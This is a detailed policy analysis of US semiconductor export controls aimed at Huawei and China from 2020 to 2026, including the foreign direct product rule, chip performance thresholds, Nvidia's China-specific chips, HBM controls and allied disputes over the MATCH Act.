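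Suppose that in 2019 HiSilicon designs a processor for a Huawei phone and a Taiwanese foundry manufactures it. The foundry can sell the chip to Huawei without US government permission. The chip never enters the United States, and it contains too little controlled American content to exceed the de minimis threshold. The existing foreign direct product rule (FDPR) does not apply either, because it covers only foreign products that are themselves sensitive enough to be controlled, and this is an ordinary phone chip.

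But the foundry uses American machines. On May 15, 2020, BIS made those machines the basis for jurisdiction in a rule that the Federal Register (2020) published four days later. BIS added a footnote to Huawei's entries on the Entity List and wrote a new version of the FDPR for companies with that footnote. The foundry now has to answer four questions.

1. *Is the chip going to a company with the footnote?* The foundry knows it is going to Huawei.
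2. *Who designed it?* HiSilicon did, and it has the footnote too.
3. *Does the plant rely on equipment that is the direct product of certain American technology or software?* The foundry etches its wafers on a machine that an American company built from its own designs, and those designs fall under one of the 16 control list entries that the rule names. A machine built in Japan from the same American designs would also count.
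4. *Is that machine essential to making the chip?* It is. Even testing equipment can qualify.

The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, even if everything in it is foreign. That means the Entity List applies, and the foundry needs a license that BIS will presumably refuse. HiSilicon's design can separately come under US control if its engineers created it with American chip design software.

Unlike the 2013 version of the FDPR for military goods, the Huawei rule depended on who the customer was, not on how sensitive the chip was. Several of the 16 entries covered technology that the United States otherwise controlled only lightly.

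The rule also made it much harder to escape US controls by leaving out American parts, because the foundry would have to replace its machines.

BIS said the rule was meant to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei's chip supply, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special Direct Product Rule for Huawei* (2020). The rule left another gap because it applied only to chips made from designs by Huawei or its listed affiliates. Huawei could still buy a standard processor designed by another company, even if the same foundry made it on the same machines.

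The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed that gap on August 17. It no longer mattered who had designed the chip, a change that Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) also highlighted. The rule now applied if the seller knew that Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user in the transaction. It also applied if the seller knew the chip would go into, or help to make or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered. A foundry could not avoid the rule by selling to an independent company that put the chips into modules for Huawei. BIS also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the list, bringing the total to 153.

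The table shows when the Taiwanese foundry needed a US license to supply Huawei.

| Date | Chip designed by HiSilicon | Standard chip designed by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 16, 2019 | No | No |
| From May 16, 2019 | No | No |
| From May 15, 2020 | Yes, but chips already in production could ship until September 14 | No |
| From August 17, 2020 | Yes | Yes |

Huawei's reported revenue fell 29 percent, from about 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its revenue from phones and other consumer products dropped by about half. Part of the decline came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. Huawei said it sold Honor because components were hard to get, so the controls probably contributed to both the sale and the lost demand for Huawei's own phones.

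BIS would use the same method in October 2022 for advanced chips going to China as a whole, but in 2020 it was still restricting individual companies. In September it warned suppliers of SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, that their exports might end up in military use, and in December it added SMIC to the Entity List. SMIC denied any relationship with the Chinese military. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, warned that the controls on Huawei and SMIC would lead foreign companies to avoid American components and machinery and cost American firms revenue they needed for research.

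Others thought the SMIC restrictions were too weak. The presumption of denial applied mainly to items uniquely capable of producing chips at 10 nanometers or below, so it might not cover a machine that could also make older chips. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul told Ross that the rule would be "utterly ineffective."

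## The October 2022 controls on chips for China

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration moved from restricting individual Chinese companies to restricting the whole country. Exporters needed a license to send advanced computing chips, or certain machines for making them, to any buyer in China, and officials would refuse most applications by default.

### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

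Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, had explained the change of aim three weeks earlier in a speech the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale," trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan thought this was no longer enough. Because so much else depends on advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

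Officials had followed the sliding scale when they loosened the controls on computers in the 1990s and on lithography machines in 2015. Under Sullivan's standard, they have no reason to relax a control just because the industry has advanced. If a threshold stays the same while chips improve, buyers limited to chips below it fall further behind every year. Even the 2010 tier criteria were less strict, since a "critical" advantage meant only that the United States had to stay ahead.

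Sullivan also pointed to Russia. After it invaded Ukraine, the United States and its partners had cut off its supply of many technologies, and he said the Russians were now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could prevent dangerous sales and also "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities."

In the September speech, Sullivan argued that a few technologies would matter most, and that 80 percent of American success might depend on 20 percent of them. He later expressed a similar idea with the phrase "high fence around a small yard," which does not appear in the speech. His selection was still broad, covering computing, biotechnology and clean energy. In the 2010 reform, Gates wanted to guard items that would be dangerous in the hands of terrorists or rogue states, whereas Sullivan wanted to keep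 the lead over one large competitor in largely commercial technologies.

### Chips and supercomputers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two entries to the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers chips above set levels of performance, and 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Exporting any of these items to China requires a license. The requirement also covers chips classified under other entries, such as those for encryption, if they reach the same performance. The three remaining license exceptions allow repairs to equipment that reached China legally, software updates for it, and shipments by or for the US government.

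The new requirement applies to some exports from China. If a Chinese company uses American software to design an advanced chip, it needs a US license to send the production design to a foundry in Taiwan. BIS explained that chips designed by Chinese companies had been used to support China's military modernization. The requirement does not apply when a company in California shows the technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff.

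A separate control depends on how the buyer will use the goods. A seller needs a license if it knows that certain listed items will help someone design, build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, and no license exceptions apply. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 meters square and 3 meters high.

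The definition is based on the combined capacity of everything in that space, so it can also include clusters of ordinary machines, which the computer controls of the 1990s did not cover.

### Chips made outside the United States

Because foreign factories make many of these products, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) it had developed for Huawei. All versions in the table require a link to specified US technology, software or equipment, but they differ in which goods and customers they cover.

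| Version | Foreign-made goods | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Any with the required US link | A listed Huawei company takes part in the sale or will use the goods in its products |
| Advanced computing, 2022 | Chips and computers that reach the performance of 3A090 or 4A090 | The goods are going to China, or into most kinds of equipment going there |
| Supercomputer, 2022 | Any with the required US link | The goods will help build or run a supercomputer in China |
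| Listed organizations, 2022 | Any with the required US link | One of 28 Chinese organizations takes part in the sale or will use the goods in its products |

The 28 organizations were already on the Entity List. They include seven national supercomputing centers, the chip designer Phytium and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. They also include the National University of Defense Technology, which used American processors to build the Tianhe supercomputers. US officials believe the university uses them for nuclear weapons work.

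### Machines and people

BIS also wanted to keep China from making advanced chips itself. Exporting certain chipmaking machines, listed in entry 3B090, to China requires a license. A broader control covers any item subject to the EAR, even if it is on no control list, when the seller knows it will help a Chinese plant that makes advanced logic or memory chips. Sellers can also need a license when they cannot find out how advanced the plant's chips are. BIS applied similar restrictions to items for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China, so the rule also affects Chinese toolmakers.

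The last part restricts what Americans may do, even when the goods involved are foreign. US citizens and companies already needed a license to support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. BIS now gave notice that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to such support, even if the person could not determine what the chips were for. For example, if a Japanese company sells a machine to an advanced Chinese plant and employs an American engineer to service it, the engineer needs a license even if the machine contains nothing American.

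The equipment controls took effect on October 7, the limits on Americans' activities on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21. Goods already in transit could be exported under the old rules until November 7. A temporary license, valid until April 2023, let foreign companies continue assembling and testing the restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere. BIS expected about 1,700 more license applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers.

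BIS issued the rule before asking for comments. Section 1758 of ECRA, which Congress had written for emerging and foundational technologies, would have required it to ask first, but BIS considered the matter too urgent. Wolf, by then a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, said in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2023) that whatever authority BIS had used, these were exactly the kind of controls Congress had discussed when it wrote the law.

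### Why the rule covers every buyer

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese foundry manufactures it, and a hospital in Shanghai orders a thousand of them to analyze X-rays. The sale needs a US license because the chips reach the performance level in 3A090, the foundry uses American machines, and the destination is China. BIS will presume that it should refuse the license, even though nobody suspects the hospital of wrongdoing.

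The main exception is for chipmaking equipment going to foreign-owned plants in China. If the owner has its headquarters in the United States or in a country in groups A:5 or A:6, such as South Korea or Taiwan, officials decide case by case. They consider the level of technology, the plant's customers and its compliance plans. The country groups of 2013 therefore helped determine which factories in China could buy American machines.

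The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed to the military value of computing to justify the rule's breadth. It said China was using advanced systems to speed up military decisions and logistics, operate autonomous weapons, jam radar, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said China was also using AI to track its citizens. BIS also cited military-civil fusion, as it had in 2020.

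In his February 2023 testimony, Wolf gave a more far-reaching reason, which was that the administration had determined that China's own capability to develop and produce these items was "a per se national security threat." If officials only needed to tell military buyers from civilian ones, they could review each sale, as they did after License Exception CIV ended. But a civilian buyer's good intentions don't remove a threat that comes from the capability itself.

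This reasoning fits chipmaking machines better than finished chips. A civilian foundry that buys an advanced machine adds to China's ability to make chips, whoever its customers are, while a hospital that imports American chips does not and might otherwise have bought from a Chinese chipmaker. The case for blocking the hospital's purchase therefore depends on the risk that the chips will be diverted, or on the view that the United States should slow down AI in China generally. BIS stated a narrower version of the second aim, which was to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests."

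Wolf distinguished between "classical" export controls, which cover items directly related to making or using a weapon, and "strategic" controls, which cover the whole supply chain that a particular country would need to produce such items. The October rule applied to the computers that help design weapons, the chips in those computers, the machines that make the chips, the items needed to build the machines, and help from American engineers. Each step back along this chain leads to more ordinary commercial goods, and Wolf asked how far back the government should go.

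He did not reject strategic controls. He had publicly supported ECRA and agreed that the regimes of the 1990s were too narrow for the problems China posed. He wanted a definition of the objective as clear as the one Gates had given in 2010, which he said "guided our efforts and mission for the next seven years." He credited Sullivan's speech with refining the administration's aims, but noted that the earlier reform was "very different than the current issue."

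### Acting alone first

The United States imposed the October controls without its allies. BIS called the new chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if one of the multilateral regimes adopted an equivalent. That was unlikely to happen soon, since the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. By contrast, 38 countries took part in the controls on Russia that Sullivan had praised. *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (2023) describes those countries as "effectively a fifth export control regime."

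Wolf considered an export control effective if it stopped or hindered the buyer from getting the item from any source, and counterproductive if foreign competitors earned the money that American companies lost and used it to overtake them. "I am not saying that all unilateral controls are bad," he told the House subcommittee, accepting that the government sometimes has to act alone, for instance in an emergency. But he expected unilateral controls to become ineffective and counterproductive eventually.

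Dutch and Japanese companies compete with American ones in chipmaking equipment. Clete Willems, another Akin Gump partner, told a House committee in February 2023 that some of these foreign competitors had suggested the rule would help their business in China. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, Willems saw many good points in the rule but thought the administration should have coordinated its release better.

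The allies followed in 2023. The Netherlands criticized the American restrictions but introduced its own controls that year on advanced machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography. The Dutch government has tightened them several times since, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). Japan imposed export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

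Wolf had predicted in May 2023 that such measures would help but leave gaps, because the allies' laws did not give their governments powers as broad as ECRA's to control items outside the multilateral regimes, restrict their citizens' work abroad or block sales to particular companies on broad security grounds. Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell goods and services that their American competitors could not. He advised the administration to assure allies that it was not pursuing a "mercantilistic plan" to help American companies at their expense, and to offer them better access to the US market in return for cooperation.

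The gaps remained in October 2025, when the House Select Committee on China found that mismatched controls had let Chinese companies legally buy nearly $40 billion worth of advanced chipmaking tools (PYMNTS, *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China's Access to Advanced Chip Tools*, 2025). Another gap concerned older lithography machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) proposes that the United States and its allies define restricted machines by what they can do, presume denial of export licenses for all of China rather than for particular companies, and limit servicing of machines already there.

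### Persuading allies or overruling them

The United States can close these gaps either by persuading allied governments to change their rules or by using the FDPR to restrict their companies' machines directly. At a congressional hearing in April 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that American controls achieve little if foreign companies can sell China the equivalent. A witness, Allen, replied that the Biden administration had pursued joint controls aggressively but that this takes time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025).

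Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation told lawmakers that November that both options should be considered. The Star's *'Close the loopholes'* (2025) reports that Wolf again put cooperation first. He also supported hiring more enforcement staff, and said only two US officers worked specifically on export controls on China.

Many in Congress have lost patience with trying to persuade allies. In February 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers wrote to the administration, urging it to press allies for country-wide controls on all the key chipmaking equipment and components that China can't make itself. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* quotes the letter, in which they also asked for deadlines after which the United States should act alone, if necessary by banning American components in the restricted machines.

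The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would turn that demand into law. Stan writes that the bill would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to match the American controls. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) says instead that the US government would have 150 days to judge whether they had done so. Both say that if the allies did not match the controls, the United States would extend its own to their equipment makers. In late November 2026 Congress was negotiating over attaching the bill to the annual defense act.

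The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). He said that if Congress passed the bill, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it." The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

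The Netherlands has shown that it will restrict sales to China, so the dispute is mainly over how much to restrict and who decides. Under COCOM, any member could block another's sale, whereas the MATCH Act would give that power only to the United States.

### Arguments over country-wide controls

Supporters of the controls regard chips as a bottleneck for AI. An AI developer needs data, software, skilled people and a great deal of computing power. Data and software are easy to copy, but an advanced chip is a physical product that few factories can make, using machines from even fewer companies. McGuire, a witness at the November 2025 hearing, argued that controls based on American technology "would be nearly impossible for any company to design around," according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

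This is a real difference from the 1990s, when buyers could build a fast computer from parts on open sale. But the bottleneck lasts only as long as China can't make enough of its own chips. Fedasiuk and Torres judged in April 2026 that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type, could almost certainly print millions of high-end logic chips that year for Huawei's AI processors. They saw this as a reason to tighten the equipment controls, though a critic could take the same estimate as a sign that China was already escaping them.

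The military argument is strongest for buyers such as the National University of Defense Technology, but BIS had already put the university on the Entity List in 2015, seven years before the country-wide controls. The example supports country-wide controls only if listed buyers can get chips through unlisted ones, or if military and civilian work are too closely connected to separate. BIS argued the second point but did not estimate how many civilian purchases end up serving the military.

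Opponents point first to the cost to American companies. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and China is a large market. Wolf noted that some people use the phrase "economic security is national security" to argue for more exports, which would fund innovation, while others use it to argue for restricting them. ECRA requires the government to keep evaluating how its controls affect American technological leadership.

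Both sides also warn that China will replace American products with its own. Critics argue that a ban forces Chinese customers to support domestic suppliers. In the February 2026 letter, lawmakers worried that continued sales of spare parts would help China develop its own machines. Sullivan had said that China was willing to spend "nearly limitless resources" on overtaking the United States, which suggests that it would seek substitutes either way. The net effect then depends on whether the controls delay China more than the extra demand speeds up its suppliers.

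Wolf warned that uncertainty about future American rules also gives foreign customers a reason to replace even harmless American parts and equipment in their supply chains. The rules' complexity adds to the uncertainty. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023) reports that chip companies called the October rules some of the most complex export controls ever issued. Cinelli, a witness, wondered how well rules protect anyone if a company needs "a technical person, an economist and a lawyer" to follow them.

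Measuring the effects might settle some of these disputes, but Wolf told the House subcommittee in May 2023 that BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate whether any of its controls worked. He asked Congress to fund an office to do this.

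## How a chip is measured: thresholds from 2022 to January 2025

The October 2022 controls applied to every buyer in China, so their effect depended heavily on how BIS defined an advanced chip. BIS set two thresholds, one for how fast a chip computes and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon had a chip for China that stayed below one of these thresholds. BIS rewrote the test in October 2023, and Nvidia again designed new chips to stay within the limits.

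### The 2022 test and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's original text of entry 3A090 controlled a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. Its transfer rate with other chips, not counting data exchanged with working memory, had to reach 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer rate matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once that have to keep passing results to each other.

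Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit, and the chip's transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia offered the A800, which was just as fast at computing but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it." The second point mattered because 3A090 also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the limit.

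Nvidia did the same with the H100, the A100's successor. The version for China, the H800, transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Fortune (2023) described this as a "clever tweak" and a new label.

Slower links between chips leave them idle while they wait for data, but engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI models on H800s without significant problems. By then, BIS had concluded that some chips outside its controls could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

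### Total processing performance

The 2022 test was also hard to apply. Commenters told BIS that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation," and the rule counted the manipulation of single bits as well as arithmetic. The rule defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total in 32 bits, so a company might have been unsure whether to use 16 or 32 in calculating the score. Using 32 would double it.

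The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) solved this by counting only one kind of step, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, consist largely of such steps. The new measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

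MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because data sheets count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

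If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS takes the speeds from the manufacturer's claims. Some chips run faster by skipping zeros, and sellers like to advertise those gains, but BIS ignores them.

Adjusted peak performance, the older measure for computers, remained in force alongside TPP. When a commenter asked which applied, BIS replied that adjusted peak performance applies to whole computers and TPP to single chips. An exporter may have to check both measures.

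### Why BIS added density

A limit on each chip's performance leaves an obvious way around it, which is to buy more chips that are individually weaker. BIS therefore added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area is measured in square millimeters and includes all of the chip's logic dies that are made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories use.

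Suppose a company divides the A100's design into three equal dies and sells each as a separate chip. Each has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could wire three of them together. But each chip's area shrinks by the same factor as its performance, so its density is still about 6, and the new rule covers it. If the company divides the design into four, each chip has a TPP of 1,248, which is below the minimum of 1,600 that BIS set, so the rule doesn't cover it. The buyer then needs four times as many chips, with extra packaging and wiring.

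The October 2023 thresholds were as follows. A chip needs to meet only one row.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips. Paragraph .b covers weaker ones that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems.

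BIS also clarified how the controls applied to products in other parts of the Commerce Control List (CCL). The 2022 rule had covered anything "elsewhere on the CCL" that reached the same performance, and exporters complained that this catch-all was almost impossible to apply. BIS replaced it with new .z paragraphs in nine named entries, a change similar to the one the planners of 2010 had wanted to make to the munitions list.

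### Three chips under the 2023 rule

After the new rule, Nvidia designed three more chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2. The H20, the most powerful of the three, uses the same die as the H100, with many of its circuits switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, both of which give the same TPP. The other speeds and the die areas below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

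| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Die area, in square millimeters | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Transfer rate, in gigabytes per second | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Result in October 2023 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | Not controlled |

The A800 and H800 computed as fast as the A100 and H100, so they also fell under 3A090.a. The A100 exceeds the thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92 by only a few percent, which suggests that BIS chose them with the A100 in mind. The H100's TPP is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H100 exceeds the TPP limit almost tenfold, which is right for the lowest threshold, 1,600.

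No row of the threshold table covers the H20. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 in 3A090.b.1. It exceeds the 1,600 in the two other rows that combine TPP with density, but its density of 2.9 is below the lower of their two density thresholds, 3.2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" with the new chips, and reported that the company already had samples and would begin mass production within a month.

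The H20's idle circuits help keep it below the density threshold. Only 78 of the die's 144 processing blocks are in use, but the density calculation uses the area of the whole die. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have come under 3A090.b. The density rule was meant to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones, but in this case it favored a large chip that was partly turned off.

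The H20 also has the H100's full transfer rate, more than twice that of the A800. BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new text of 3A090 does not contain one. The test remained only in 3A991, an entry for less advanced chips. Nvidia had reduced the transfer rate but not the computing speed in 2022, and in 2023 it reduced the computing speed instead.

### What TPP leaves out

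TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, which matters more for training a model than for inference, the work a finished model does to answer a question. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. A chip with faster memory can therefore outperform one that calculates faster. The H20's TPP was less than a sixth of the standard H100's, but it reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, somewhat more than the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 was over 20 percent faster at language-model inference.

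IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that this became a serious gap because inference had become part of building the best models. Inference was only a small part of frontier development when BIS wrote its controls, but developers now use it to generate artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also perform better when they use more computing power on each answer.

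The argument is good, but the limit on TPP still serves a purpose. A company that trains a model on H20s needs nearly seven of them to match the peak calculating speed of one H100, and must pay for the power and buildings to run them. The 2023 rule made training more expensive in China but had little effect on inference. The dispute over the H20 continued into 2025, when the government began to bargain with Nvidia over licenses.

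### Gaming cards and a 25-day notice

Graphics cards for video games perform much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and BIS did not want to control more of them every year as they improved. It therefore treated chips differently depending on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers.

| Chip's performance | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
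|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | Notice under License Exception NAC |
| TPP below 4,800, but within 3A090.a | License | Not covered by 3A090 |
| Within 3A090.b | Notice under License Exception NAC | Not covered by 3A090 |

The license exception NAC stands for Notified Advanced Computing. For example, a company that wants to sell gaming cards with a TPP of 5,000 to a Chinese retailer needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other agencies have 25 days to review the sale. If nobody objects, the company gets a confirmation number and can ship the whole order. Otherwise, it cannot use the exception. The exception never covers military buyers or uses.

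NAC resembles the ten-day notices Congress required in 1997 for computers going to China more than it resembles the license exceptions of the 2010 reform, which exporters could generally use without advance review. In December 2024 BIS added that it would decide license applications for NAC-eligible chips case by case instead of presuming denial, so an exporter could still get a license after an objection to its notice.

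The words "designed or marketed" made the rules depend again on the maker's intentions, which the positive lists were meant to exclude. Two chips with identical scores can face different rules if one is sold for servers and the other for games. The distinction spares ordinary consumers, but a buyer can still put gaming cards in a data center. BIS limited that risk by requiring a notice for the most powerful cards.

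### Where the company has its headquarters

The 2022 license requirement applied to China, and BIS soon extended it to Macau. Chinese companies could still order chips through subsidiaries elsewhere or use data centers abroad, and BIS cited public reports that they were doing both. In October 2023, BIS responded by widening the list of countries and adding a test of who owns the buyer.

The list uses the EAR's existing country groups. Exporters now needed a license to send chips covered by 3A090 to countries in Group D:1 (national security concern), D:4 (missile concern) or D:5 (arms embargo, including China), unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. For example, selling AI chips to a local company in the United Arab Emirates, which is in D:4, required a license, but BIS would presume approval. It would presume denial for buyers in D:5 countries or Macau.

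Under the ownership test, a supplier needs a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. For example, a supplier needs a license to send H100s to a Chinese cloud company's data center in Germany, but not to a German competitor's. BIS extended the advanced computing version of the FDPR in the same way, so the test also covers chips from foreign factories if they depend on US technology.

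An exporter can usually find out where a company has its headquarters, which is much easier than finding out whether it works for the Chinese military. The headquarters test also saves BIS from having to name each subsidiary, as it had done with more than 150 Huawei affiliates. But it treats every company from a D:5 country alike. It also applies to those who receive the chips, not those who use them remotely, so a Chinese developer could still rent computing power from a German provider. BIS asked cloud companies for advice on this problem but did not resolve it.

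### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked memory dies placed next to the processor, so it can supply data much faster than ordinary memory. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that almost all advanced AI chips for data centers use HBM, and that Chinese ones depend on imports. Withholding it would slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips.

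The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack that supplies 400 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimeters has a density of 4, twice the limit. BIS measured density because a designer could otherwise replace one large stack with several small ones at little extra cost. Every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit, so BIS had in effect controlled all HBM.

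Suppliers need a license to send HBM to China, the other D:5 countries or Macau, or to companies from those places that operate elsewhere. BIS presumes it will deny the license unless the buyer is a foreign company from outside those places. A new license exception lets US and allied companies send less advanced HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China that US or allied companies own and run. The companies must track every unit they send and receive.

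The control applies only to HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer packages it with a processor, the processor's TPP and density determine whether the product needs a license. BIS considered this sufficient, but the H20 contains 96 gigabytes of HBM and fell below the processor limits. So when the memory control took effect, Chinese companies could no longer buy HBM for their own chips but could still get it inside an H20.

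The same rule changed how BIS identified advanced memory factories, again because engineers could work around the old measure. BIS had used an 18-nanometer limit on half-pitch, a measure of how closely a chip's features are spaced. Manufacturers found they could fit in much more memory by making the cells more compact or stacking them, without reducing the half-pitch. BIS replaced the half-pitch limit with limits on the size of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter.

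### The foundry rule of January 2025

Applying any of these thresholds requires knowing how powerful a chip is. The foundry that makes the chip often has to rely on what the designer tells it. The foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design, and even an engineer who can study the design may struggle to work out the chip's performance. If another company packages the chip, it can combine several modest dies into a powerful product after they leave the foundry.

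In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, and that Chinese buyers were persistently using intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The presumption depends on the manufacturing process, which a foundry always knows. It covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End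 Fabricators*.

That presumption covers many harmless chips, including the processors in most modern phones. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. A trusted designer can attest that the chip falls below the threshold. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted places, and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can also confirm the transistor count.

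If a Chinese company designs a phone processor and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, BIS will not accept the company's own statement that the chip needs no 3A090 license, because the company is headquartered in China. The foundry can still ship the processor without that license if it packages the chip in Taiwan, counts the transistors and finds that the count is low enough. An American designer on the approved list would only have to sign a statement.

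BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging companies. Other designers from Taiwan and most allied countries counted as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their products, which the foundry passed to BIS every quarter. From April 13, 2026, a new designer would also have to apply for approval, and its temporary status would end after 180 days. BIS changed parts of the rule in 2026. The lists favor large, established companies, and a small designer has to do more paperwork or find an approved packager, but BIS no longer has to rely on an unknown customer's description of its own product.

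### Should the thresholds move?

BIS promised to review its thresholds regularly and acknowledged that they might need to change "over time," but it set no timetable or formula. In the 1990s officials had raised the limits on computers as the market advanced. The 2023 revision instead lowered the minimum TPP for some chips from 4,800 to 1,600.

Leaving the limits unchanged serves Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. Setting them by a formula, such as a fixed fraction of the best chip on sale, would let them rise predictably with the market but would restore the "sliding scale" he rejected.

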